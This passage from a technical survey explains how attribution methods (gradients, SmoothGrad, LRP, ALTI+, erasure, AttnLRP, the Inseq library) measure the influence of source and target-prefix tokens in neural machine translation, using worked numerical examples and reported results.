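If $e_i$ is the embedding of prefix token $y_i$, and $y_0$ is the start marker, the gradients at step $t$ are

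$$g_i = \frac{\partial P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)}{\partial e_i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, t-1$$

The scores treat the prefix, including "ladies", as fixed, which limits what they can explain. The model may have written "ladies" because of "Kolleginnen", which would then affect "gentlemen" both directly and through "ladies". The scores for the German words at this step measure only the direct effect, although some methods for language models also trace influence through the generated tokens.

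#### Which token each score belongs to

The decoder reads the target shifted by one place, so each position holds the token before the one it predicts:

| Decoder position | Token it reads | Token it predicts | Gradient of "gentlemen" at the token it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | Commissioner | can be non-zero |
| 2 | Commissioner | , | can be non-zero |
| 3 | , | ladies | can be non-zero |
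| 4 | ladies | and | can be non-zero |
| 5 | and | gentlemen | can be non-zero |
| 6 | gentlemen | , | exactly zero |
| 7 | , | I | exactly zero |

Under force decoding, the decoder normally reads the whole target text at once, so the embeddings at positions 6 and 7 are already in memory. The self-attention mask prevents them from affecting the probability of "gentlemen", so their gradients are exactly zero. Programmers can use this to check their code, since a non-zero score on a later token means the code contains a mistake.

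Labelling errors are harder to notice. If a program labels each gradient with the token that the position predicts, the score for "ladies" appears under "and", and the score for "and" appears under "gentlemen". As a result, "gentlemen" seems to contribute to its own prediction.

#### The direct route from the latest token

The latest token has a more direct route to the prediction than the rest of the prefix. Leaving out a constant, Ferrando and colleagues write the decoder's self-attention block as

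$$\tilde{y}_t = \text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{t-1} F_t(y_j) + y_{t-1}\Big)$$

where $F_t(y_j)$ is the vector that attention takes from token $j$. The second term is the residual connection. When the model predicts "gentlemen", $y_{t-1}$ is the vector for "and", which enters both through attention and on its own. "Ladies" can reach this position only through attention.

Every decoder layer has this residual connection, so "and" can have a large gradient even where its attention weights are small. The word does influence the prediction, but its influence may have more to do with grammar than with the choice of "gentlemen" over another noun, as with "from" in Yin and Neubig's "barking" example.

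#### Shared embedding tables

Translation models often use one vocabulary and one embedding table for both languages. The original Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues also uses this table in its output layer, where a token's logit is the dot product of the token's row and the decoder's final vector. The row for "bur", the first piece of "Burtone", can therefore enter the computation in three places: the German source, the English prefix and the output layer.

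The gradient with respect to the table itself is the sum over all these uses. If, in one dimension, the source occurrence of "bur" contributes 0.3, the prefix occurrence −0.2 and the output layer 0.6, the total is 0.7, which is not the gradient for either occurrence. The softmax also includes every word in the vocabulary, so words in neither input get non-zero gradients, as do later target words. Taking the gradient at the separate copies from step 2 avoids both problems.

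### Saliency over a noisy prefix

Researchers computed gradients for prefix words before anyone presented them as an extension of saliency for translation. In 2015, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent network on four million English sentences to reproduce its own input. When it predicted "boring", the words "plot" and "is", which it had already produced, mattered more than the matching region of the input. They concluded that the influence of the input fades as the output grows. Their network passed the whole input to the decoder as a single vector, so this may not hold for a Transformer, which can attend to the source at every step. The later comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues defined both the L1 norm and gradient × input for source and prefix words.

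Ferrando and Costa-jussà combined prefix gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input. Their score for prefix token $y_i$ when the model predicts $y_t$ is

$$\psi(y_i, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\|\nabla_{y_i} P(y_t \mid \hat{y}^{\,n}_{<t},\, x)\big\|$$

where $y_i$ in the gradient stands for the token's embedding and $\hat{y}^{\,n}_{<t}$ is the $n$-th noisy copy of the prefix. The source stays free of noise. The formula averages the norms of the gradients, not the signed gradients.

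The standard deviation of the noise is 1 per cent of each embedding's length, so it scales with the embedding, unlike the fixed 0.15 that Ding and colleagues used. But if each of 512 dimensions gets independent noise of this size, the embedding moves by about 23 per cent of its length (0.01 × √512).

#### What the examples show

The model was a six-layer Transformer with four attention heads per layer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained it on 1.9 million German-English sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and their test set was the 508 pairs with human alignments that Ding and colleagues had also used. They illustrated the prefix scores with the debate sentence under force decoding:

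| Word or piece predicted | Prefix token with a high score | Distance back |
|---|---|---|
| gentlemen | ladies | 2 tokens |
| by | begin | 1 token |
| t (from "Burtone") | bur | 1 token |
| for | thanking | 5 tokens |

All four pairs make sense. "Ladies and gentlemen" is a set phrase, "begin by" and "thanking … for" are common constructions, and "bur" is the start of the name that "t" continues. But "begin" and "bur" come right before the predicted token, where the residual connection can produce a high score anyway. "Ladies" and "thanking" are stronger evidence because attention has to carry their influence past other words.

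Ferrando and colleagues later found similar dependencies with a method that doesn't use gradients. In a multilingual model translating from Spanish, "for" relied on "thanks", "Williams" on "Mr." and "into" on "introducing". This makes it less likely that the earlier pattern was specific to one model or method, though these examples were also selected.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the gradient norm, but their Taylor argument supports gradient × input. The norm doesn't show whether "ladies" raised the probability of "gentlemen", or how much that probability would fall without the word. A simple check for this sentence would be to replace "ladies" with another word and record the probability of "gentlemen".

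They also did not test the prefix scores quantitatively. Their statistics for the whole test set cover attention and word alignment, so the evidence for the prefix scores is that they look reasonable on one sentence. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Measuring the source and the prefix separately

To compare the two inputs, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used a different measure that needs no gradients. They added noise to all the source embeddings, left the prefix unchanged, and recorded the variance of the output probability over many noisy copies:

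$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{\,n}) - \bar{P}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average probability over the copies. The prefix measure, $C_T$, adds noise to the prefix and leaves the source unchanged. In the debate sentence, the prefix contributed strongly to "gentlemen" and was the main influence on "by". The model predicted "bur" almost entirely from the source, as one would expect for the start of an unfamiliar name. It still relied heavily on the source for "t" and "one", but the earlier pieces of the name now contributed too.

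These measures are more closely related to saliency than they look. For small noise, the linear approximation gives

$$C_S \approx \lambda^2 \sum_j \|x_j\|^2\, \|g_j\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise level of 1 per cent, $x_j$ the embedding of source token $j$ and $g_j$ its gradient. The variance therefore combines the gradient norm with the embedding's length, which the saliency score leaves out. Each measure also covers a whole sequence at once, so it can show that the prefix mattered to "gentlemen" but not that "ladies" was the word responsible.

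Like plain gradients, both measures can miss saturated influences. If either "ladies and" or "Kollegen" alone is enough to make "gentlemen" almost certain, both variances will be close to zero.

### Why attention goes to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the two kinds of score to explain a common failure of cross-attention. In the best layer for alignment, many target words attended mostly to the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop of the source. Three types of these errors made up 60.6 per cent of all alignment errors: ordinary words linked to an end token, words without a direct translation, and the later pieces of split words.

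The explanation depends on the value vectors, which attention weights and then sums. In the trained model, the value vector for the end-of-sentence marker had a length of almost zero in every head. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. But if it gives most of its weight to the end-of-sentence marker, it adds very little to the decoder.

Suppose the value vector for "Kollegen" has length 5 and the one for the end marker has length 0.1. If the weights are 0.9 on "Kollegen" and 0.1 on the marker, the weighted sum has a length of about 4.5. If the weights are swapped, its length is at most 0.59, and the source adds so little that the prefix dominates the result.

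For "and", "gentlemen" and the comma, the output of the cross-attention block was indeed short, and the variance measure gave the source a small role. The model ended up with a nearly empty token in all five training runs with different random seeds, though in one run it was the full stop instead of the marker. The encoder's vectors for end tokens pointed away from those for other tokens. Ferrando and Costa-jussà suggested, without testing it, that end tokens contain very little information about the source sentence.

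Ferrando and colleagues followed this up on 1,000 sentences from a different test set and found that, in almost every layer, attention to the end marker correlated strongly with the contribution of the residual connection. Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic, because shifting weight to a near-zero vector shrinks the source's part of the sum. The correlation supports the claim about what such attention does, but it doesn't show that relying on the prefix causes the shift in attention. The model might equally attend to the end marker because no source word matches, and rely on the prefix as a result.

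#### Which words rely on the prefix

The part-of-speech figures cover the whole test set. They give the percentage of target tokens in each class that put more than half of their attention on end tokens:

| Part of speech | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Adpositions (such as "of" and "by") | 49.1 |
| Particles | 33.9 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7 |
| Nouns | 24.0 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 23.8 |
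| Adverbs | 17.3 |
| Proper nouns | 16.0 |
| Pronouns | 14.0 |
| Adjectives | 13.1 |
| Verbs | 12.4 |
| Determiners | 9.4 |
| Numbers | 6.8 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5 |

Adpositions often depend on the word before them, as "by" does in "begin by", so their place at the top fits the explanation. The low position of numbers fits too, since the prefix rarely determines them. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to attend to end tokens, but the table only partly supports this. Determiners and auxiliary verbs are function words too, yet they have two of the three lowest figures, while nouns come fourth. The figures also measure attention, not the prefix's influence, so they support the explanation only if the link between the two holds across the test set.

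#### Better alignments from attention

If end tokens cause many alignment errors, ignoring them should help. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the attention weights on these tokens to zero and chose the highest-scoring source word among the rest. They also replaced the plain average over heads with a weighted one, which gives a head more weight if the gradients of the output with respect to its value vectors are larger. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER), averaged over the five training runs. "Decoder output" means the attention weights come from the step that predicts the word, and "decoder input" means they come from the next step, which takes the word as input.

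| Method | Decoder output | Decoder input |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weighted heads | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| End tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Weighted heads and masking | 38.5 | 22.1 |

For the decoder output, masking accounted for nearly all of the improvement from 47.7 to 38.5. The combined result is slightly worse than the 36.4 that Ding and colleagues obtained with smoothed gradients on the same language pair, though with a separately trained model. For the decoder input, the two changes together came close to the statistical aligner GIZA++, which scored 21.0.

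The improvement shows that attention still identifies relevant source words once the end tokens are masked. But it doesn't make the attention map a better explanation of "gentlemen". If the model put most of its weight on the end marker because the prefix was enough to predict the word, masking the marker makes the map show a clear link to a German word that the model hardly used.

### Comparing scores across the two inputs

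Once both inputs have scores, it is tempting to add up each side and read the totals as percentages. A function with one source value $s$ and one prefix value $p$ shows why this can go wrong:

$$z = 2s + p + sp$$

The term $sp$ is an interaction, an effect that needs both inputs. At $s = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the output is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. The gradient is $2 + p = 2.5$ for the source and $1 + s = 2$ for the prefix. Gradient × input therefore gives 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 for the source and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the prefix. These scores add up to 3.5, which is 0.5 more than the output because both include the full interaction.

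Integrated gradients from a zero baseline average the gradients along the path on which $s$ and $p$ grow together:

$$\text{IG}_s = 1 \times \int_0^1 (2 + 0.5\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2.25, \qquad \text{IG}_p = 0.5 \times \int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.75$$

These scores add up to 3, because each includes half of the interaction. Leaving out the prefix would change the source score as well. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, the path runs only from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, and the source score is 2.5 because it now includes the whole interaction.

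Gradients also depend on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose another model stores the prefix value at twice the scale, as $q = 2p$, and its next layer halves it again. This model computes $z = 2s + 0.5q + 0.5sq$, which gives the same output for every sentence, but its gradient for the prefix is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 instead of 2. The last column of the table gives the prefix score in the second model:

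| Measure | Source | Prefix | Prefix at twice the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variance with 1% noise | 0.000625 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Treating the gradients as shares would give the prefix 44 per cent in the first model and 29 per cent in the second, although the two make identical predictions. The other measures are the same in both models, because they multiply the gradient by something that grows with the embedding. For the variance, this is an advantage of setting the noise relative to the embedding's length.

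The variance still doesn't give a share, because it squares each effect. In this example, it makes the source 6.25 times as important as the prefix, compared with three times for integrated gradients. In real models, source and prefix embeddings can also have different typical lengths if they come from separate tables. A shared table reduces this problem, but the gradient norms still don't add up to the output. Summed norms also depend on the number of tokens. Twenty source tokens with a norm of 0.1 each add up to 2, whereas two prefix tokens with a norm of 0.5 each add up to only 1.

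Gradient norms are therefore best used to rank tokens within the prefix. Even there, a token whose embedding has a small norm may get a large gradient only because the model has to amplify it. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 extension does not measure the relative contributions of source and prefix. Methods that divide a fixed total between the two inputs are better suited to comparing them.

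### Prefix scores in Inseq

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library for attribution in text-generating models, which lets users compute prefix scores without writing the backward pass. It includes gradient norms, gradient × input, integrated gradients, Sanyal and Ren's discretized version of integrated gradients, attention weights and several methods that remove parts of the input. For encoder-decoder models, the "attribute_target" setting scores the target prefix as well as the source.

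Sarti and colleagues recommend including the prefix in most cases and leaving it out for tasks such as word alignment. They asked Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" It answered "yes" and then produced the end-of-sentence marker. The "yes" in the prefix helped explain why it stopped there, which scores for the question alone could not have shown.

The library normally has the model generate a text, then scores it step by step. Users can also supply their own target text, which amounts to force decoding, or explain a contrast between two words instead of a single probability. It also offers several ways to combine the scores for word pieces and embedding dimensions.

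#### A pronoun that follows the prefix

Sarti and colleagues give an example in which the source scores alone would mislead. M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means "his job". The table shows the scores for "zijn" (his):

| Source token | Score | Prefix token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.03 | De | 0.06 |
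| teacher | 0.03 | leraar | 0.13 |
| loses | 0.07 | verliest | 0.18 |
| her | 0.21 | | |
| job | 0.10 | | |

A source-only map would link "zijn" to "her", as an annotator would, but would not show why the gender changed. The prefix scores suggest a reason, since "leraar", which means a male teacher, has a score more than four times that of "teacher". When Sarti and colleagues instead used the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and the correct pronoun "haar" (her), the noun's score for the pronoun was 0.18 higher. They suspect the model has a strong bias towards masculine forms.

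This is only one sentence, and the highest prefix score belongs to "verliest" (loses), the word right before the pronoun. Sarti and colleagues multiplied each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and took the L2 norm of the result. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't affect this score, but the score has no sign, so positive and negative contributions look the same. The totals of 0.44 and 0.37 don't show that the source was responsible for slightly more than half of the decision.

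Sarti and colleagues advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings or showing them to end users. The library makes it easy to compare methods but has no built-in test of faithfulness. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) nonetheless presents a tool that uses Inseq to compute heatmaps and a second language model to describe them in words. A fluent description may make the scores more convincing without making them more accurate.

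### Tests that include the prefix

Li, Liu and colleagues came closer to a quantitative test of prefix scores than the debate example did. For every prediction, they took the highest-scoring source word and the highest-scoring prefix word. They trained small networks to guess, from these two words alone, which word the translation model ranked first. The guess should be easy if the scoring method finds the words the model relied on.

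They measured the result by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the network was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The table gives the best result for each method on a German-English dataset of translated talks. One of the methods, prediction difference, is a form of erasure. The recurrent model has no attention result because it had no attention over the prefix.

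| Method | Transformer | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Gradient norm | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Attention | 13.8 | – |
| Gradient × input | 119.5 | 154.9 |

The Transformer ranking was the same on all six translation datasets, which covered German, Chinese and French, and it did not change when Li and colleagues selected more words from each side. This gives some support to the norm that Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose. The poor result for gradient × input fits its high AER on the Transformer in the experiments by Ding and colleagues, where smoothing helped greatly. Li and colleagues did not smooth the gradients, so gradient × input might still do well with smoothing.

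The test always combines one source word with one prefix word, so a method could do well by choosing good source words and nearly useless prefix words. Training the small network on the prefix word alone would show how useful the prefix words are. The selection can also reveal part of the answer, since each method chooses its words using the same prediction that the network has to guess. Choosing the best words from each side separately does avoid comparing source scores with prefix scores.

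In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, but only on the source. They used Inseq to compute eight kinds of attribution map for existing translation models, fed each map into the attention of a new "student" model, and measured how well the student reproduced the original model's translations. For German-English, the student's BLEU score was 54.6 without a map. When the maps were combined with attention in the same way, it was 66.6 with gradient norms, 67.3 with integrated gradients and 75.4 with attention weights.

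These results do not settle which map is most faithful. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the finished translations and gave them to the student even at test time, so a map could contain hints about the answer. They also found that maps helped more when a separate Transformer could accurately reproduce their highest scores, which may favour maps that come from attention. All the maps linked target words to source words, so the experiment did not test whether a method can identify the role of "ladies" in predicting "gentlemen".

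## How much of a prediction comes from the source and how much from the target

Gradient norms can rank the words of the prefix, but they cannot measure how much of a prediction came from the prefix and how much from the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured these shares with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. LRP passes one output value backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same.

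### Dividing the output layer by layer

The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance. If $f$ is the output value and $R_i^{(l)}$ the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, LRP requires, for every layer $l$,

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f$$

This is the conservation rule. It resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, but it applies to every layer, and the total is the output itself instead of a difference from a baseline.

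Conservation fixes the total but not how to divide it. For that, Voita and colleagues used the αβ-rule. In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. Leaving out bias terms, the amount that $j$ passes to $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

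where $z^{+}$ keeps only positive values and $z^{-}$ only negative ones. If a neuron feeds several neurons in the next layer, its relevance is the sum of what they all pass back.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and three inputs, which carry information from "Kollegen", "Kommissar" and "ladies". The table shows three ways to divide that relevance among the inputs. The last column uses the ε-rule, another common choice, which divides each contribution by their sum, with a tiny number ε added to that sum to avoid division by zero.

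| Input | Contribution | α = 1, β = 0 | α = β = ½ | ε-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kollegen (source) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Kommissar (source) | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| ladies (prefix) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| **Source total** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Every column adds up to 1, so all three rules satisfy conservation, yet the source share ranges from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

Voita and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0. This keeps every share between 0 and 1, but makes a word that counted against the prediction look the same as one that had no effect. They also tried α = β = ½ and rejected it because the patterns in the heatmaps did not seem reasonable. In the example, that setting does give the largest share to "Kommissar", which lowered the output, but they rejected it because it looked implausible, not because it failed a test of faithfulness.

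#### Softmax, normalization and residual connections

Not every operation in a Transformer is a weighted sum. For softmax, layer normalization and residual connections, Voita and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion with a zero vector as the reference point. The contribution of input $i$ to output $j$ of an operation with $n$ inputs becomes

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f_j(0) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x) \cdot x_i$$

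The first term splits the output at zero input equally among the inputs, and the second is gradient × input for this operation alone. The αβ-rule then divides the relevance as before.

A residual connection adds two vectors, so its output is 0 when both are zero, and its derivative with respect to each is 1. Each vector therefore contributes its own value to the sum. If the attention block adds 1 to an incoming value of 3 in some dimension, the block receives 25 per cent of the relevance and the incoming vector receives 75 per cent.

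For the softmax, suppose a position has only two attention scores, 2 and 0, which give the first a weight of 0.88. If both scores were zero, the weight would be 0.5, so each score starts with half of this, a contribution of 0.25. Gradient × input adds 0.21 for the first score and nothing for the second. The contributions are then 0.46 and 0.25, so the first score receives 65 per cent of the relevance and the second receives 35 per cent, even though it is zero.

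#### From the decoder into the encoder

An encoder-decoder model is not a single stack of layers, so the relevance has to follow two routes:

1. Start with the largest logit at the current step, which belongs to the model's top choice.
2. Pass its relevance down through the decoder. In each layer, part of it leaks through cross-attention to the encoder's output vectors.
3. Below the last decoder layer, assign what remains to the tokens of the prefix.
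4. Collect everything that leaked and pass it down through the encoder to the source tokens.
5. Add up the relevance over each token's embedding dimensions and divide by the total.

In a decoder with two layers, the upper layer might leak 0.3 of the relevance and the lower layer another 0.2. The prefix then has a share of 0.5, and the encoder divides the other 0.5 among the German tokens. At every step $t$,

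$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

For the first target word, the source share is 1 by definition, because Voita and colleagues do not count the start marker as part of the prefix.

When the calculation starts from the largest logit, the shares explain the model's top choice, even if force decoding supplies a different word. At step 1 of the debate sentence, they would describe "Mr" and not "Commissioner". The shares also include influences that raise every word's logit equally, so they don't measure how much the source and target each contribute to the choice between words.

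### How the source share changes

Voita and colleagues trained English-French Transformers on random subsets of 1 to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged each result over 1,000 sentence pairs of the same length, such as 20 source and 23 target tokens, and found the same patterns at other lengths. Most of their results are for the model trained on 1 million pairs.

The source's share of each prediction fell as the translation grew, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence marker. Voita and colleagues expected the general decline, because a longer target prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and makes fluency harder to maintain. The drop at the end also makes sense, since the prefix shows whether the sentence is complete.

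They used entropy to measure how widely relevance was spread within each input. Source entropy rose until about two thirds of the translation was finished and then fell, but it was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end marker. Prefix entropy rose with prefix length, which they took as evidence that the model actually uses longer contexts. However, spreading relevance evenly over 20 tokens gives a higher entropy than spreading it over five, so some of this rise could come from length alone.

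#### Unrelated prefixes

When the prefix came from the model's own translation instead of the human one, the source share was higher and the relevance was concentrated on fewer source words. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model's translations are simpler, with fewer rare words and less reordering.

They then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence from the same test set. The source share dropped sharply at every position, even with a prefix of one token. They interpret this as the model starting to hallucinate. But the shares describe the model's top choice, which after an unrelated prefix may be a natural continuation of the wrong sentence. A low source share accurately describes that step, but it does not show whether the model would return to the source a few words later.

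A model normally trains on correct prefixes but in use has to work with its own mistakes, a mismatch called exposure bias. To test whether this bias makes models rely too heavily on the prefix, Voita and colleagues compared ordinary training with two alternatives. Minimum risk training has the model generate candidate translations and lowers the expected error over them, so the model learns from its own output. Word dropout replaces 10 per cent of either the source or the target tokens with random ones.

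| Training method | Source share, model's own prefix | Source share, unrelated prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | higher | highest of all |
| Word dropout in the target | higher | higher |
| Word dropout in the source | little change | lower |

The entries compare each method with ordinary training. The dropout results are a useful check on the measure, because making one input unreliable during training should make the model depend on it less. Minimum risk training also concentrated the relevance on fewer source words. This is consistent with Wang and Sennrich's 2020 finding, as reported by Voita and colleagues, that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations.

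#### More data and longer training

Models trained on more data generally had a higher source share, concentrated on fewer words. During training, the source share changed in three stages. It first fell, while relevance became more concentrated in both inputs. Then it rose, and relevance became less concentrated in both. In the third stage, which was much slower, the source share fell again. After about 20,000 training batches, the distribution of relevance was already close to its final form. One plausible reading is that the model learns to write likely French before it learns to make the French depend on the English, but the shares alone are not enough to confirm this.

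Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same kind of measurement to models trained with and without human translations. They also found distinct stages, but their results on the amount of data differ. For English-French, models trained on less data relied heavily on the source. Models trained only on human translations had the lowest source share. Adding back-translation, in which the model produces its own training pairs from untranslated text, raised it. For Gujarati, the order was reversed.

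Their models also started from a pretrained language model, unlike those of Voita and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference. The Gujarati models translated very poorly, with BLEU scores between 0.4 and 2.65, so their shares are weak evidence of how competent models translate. The results still make it risky to treat a higher source share as a general sign of better training.

### ALTI+

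Voita and colleagues report averages over a dataset, not explanations of single predictions. Ferrando and colleagues designed ALTI+ to score every source and prefix token for each prediction. It measures how much each vector contributes within a layer and multiplies these contributions across layers, without using gradients.

An attention block's output is a sum of vectors, one for each input position, including the residual connection. Once the scale used by layer normalization is known, the normalized output is also such a sum. ALTI+ gives a larger share to a vector that lies closer to the total:

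$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\; \|\tilde{y}\|_1 - \|\tilde{y} - T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \|\tilde{y}\|_1 - \|\tilde{y} - T_k\|_1)}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the output and $T_j$ the vector from input $j$. Suppose the output of cross-attention is (2, 1), the sum of (2, 0) from the source and (0, 1) from the residual connection. The output has an L1 norm of 3, and the two vectors are at distances 1 and 2 from it. That leaves 2 and 1, so the source contributes 67 per cent and the residual connection 33 per cent. If the vectors were (3, 1) and (−1, 0), the second would be at distance 4 and contribute nothing. Like the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, ALTI+ gives no negative scores.

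The full calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the contributions in each encoder layer and multiply the resulting matrices. This shows how much each source token contributes to each encoder output.
2. In each decoder layer, divide the result of cross-attention between the encoder outputs and the residual connection, which carries the prefix.
3. Divide the residual connection's share among the prefix tokens according to their contributions in self-attention.
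4. Combine the decoder layers from the bottom up.

The last step matters because the decoder's vectors already contain source information after the first layer. Suppose every position in the lower of two layers gets 60 per cent of its content from the source. If the upper layer takes 30 per cent of its content directly from the source and 70 per cent from the decoder's own vectors, the total source share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The calculation leaves out the decoder's feed-forward blocks, which transform each position's vector separately between the attention blocks.

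#### Tests on alignment and mixing

Ferrando and colleagues compared the cross-attention contributions in layer 5 of a German-English model with human word alignments. Averaged over five training runs, the alignment error rate was 38.8 for these contributions, 41.4 for the best earlier method based on vector lengths, and 47.7 for the attention weights. This supports the way ALTI+ measures contributions within one layer, but the comparison doesn't test the combined scores for the whole model or the scores for the prefix.

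In the German-English model, the method attributed 41 per cent of each final encoder vector to the source token at the same position. In a multilingual model, the figure was just over 47 per cent. More than half of the encoder's vector for "Kollegen" may therefore come from other German words, but a method that stops at the encoder's outputs would attribute all of it to "Kollegen".

#### Hallucinations

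A hallucinated translation should have a low source share. To produce such translations, Ferrando and colleagues inserted a token for an unknown word into the prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the translation scored at least 20 BLEU without the token and no more than 3 with it. In these cases, the source share fell sharply and the model's predictions depended little on the source.

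The result agrees with what Voita and colleagues found for unrelated prefixes, although the two groups calculated the shares differently. But Ferrando and colleagues compared disturbed translations with undisturbed ones, so the inserted token itself may have lowered the source share. Disturbed translations that stayed accurate would make a better comparison.

Dale and colleagues (2022) later used source contributions to detect hallucinations, and Zaranis and colleagues (2024) studied how much different parts of the context contribute when language models translate. A low source share for a single word is often harmless, so hallucinations can't be detected from single words alone. In the debate sentence, for example, "by" came mainly from the prefix, and the translation was correct.

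#### Languages with little training data

Ferrando and colleagues also studied M2M, a multilingual model, on English, French, Spanish, Zulu and Xhosa. When the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which have little training data, the source share was much lower than in the opposite direction. They suggest that a prefix in one of these languages may act like a disturbed prefix and make the model more likely to hallucinate, though they call for more research. Tokenization could also lower the source share. If the model splits Zulu words into more pieces, more of its predictions will complete a word it has already begun, and those predictions depend on the prefix.

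#### No explanation of a chosen word

ALTI+ stops at the decoder's final vector, before the model turns it into logits and probabilities, so at step 1 of the debate sentence it gives the same scores whether the analyst asks about "Commissioner" or "Mr". Ding and colleagues had raised the same objection to attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that gradient-based methods don't have it. LRP doesn't either, because an analyst can start it from any word's logit.

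### Erasure

A more direct way to measure influence is to remove a token and run the model again. Ferrando and colleagues describe a method of this kind from *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), which deletes specific tokens and records the change in the predicted probability. In general, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

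where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. The score has a clear meaning, has a sign, and can start from any output word. It needs one extra forward pass for each token.

Erasure scores don't have to add up to the output, so they can't be read as shares of it. In the earlier example $z = 2s + p + sp$, with $s = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and an output of 3, erasing the source lowers the output by 2.5 and erasing the prefix lowers it by 1. As with gradient × input, the scores add up to 3.5 because both include the interaction term $sp$. When the source and prefix provide redundant evidence, the scores add up to less than the output.

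Erasing the whole source at once is also a problem because a translation model never learned to work without one. Voita and colleagues describe how Ma, Li and Koehn (2018) tried to avoid this by training a second decoder that could not see the source and measuring how far its predictions differed from the main decoder's. Voita and colleagues object that even if the two decoders make similar predictions, the main one may still be using the source. The second decoder only shows what a model could predict from the target prefix alone.

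### AttnLRP and gradient × input

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) raised two main objections to how earlier versions of LRP, including the one Voita and colleagues used, handled attention.

Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. Applying the usual rule for linear layers to each factor in turn gives each the full relevance, which doubles the total. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) add in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that Voita and colleagues restored the total by rescaling the relevance afterwards. If so, the attention steps did not conserve relevance themselves, and the source and target shares add up to 1 partly because of the rescaling.

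The other objection concerns the softmax. In the example with attention scores of 2 and 0, the zero score received 35 per cent of the relevance. The next step backwards distributes that amount among the inputs that produced the zero, which can require dividing by a number close to zero. On a text about Mount Everest, two older treatments of the softmax produced relevance values of up to about $\pm 10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. The version with α = 1 and β = 0 may be less prone to this problem because it divides by the sum of positive contributions, which can be well above zero even when the total is close to zero.

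#### The new rules

AttnLRP uses the ε-rule for linear layers and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions. Three further rules cover the rest of the Transformer:

- For a product of two values, each gets half of the relevance.
- For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, input $i$ gets $x_i (R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$.
- For layer normalization, the scale counts as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged.

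With attention scores of 2 and 0 and all the relevance on the first weight, the softmax rule gives the first score a relevance of 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs cannot account for all of the output. The tokens' relevance therefore generally doesn't add up to the full logit, and source and prefix shares would need rescaling here too.

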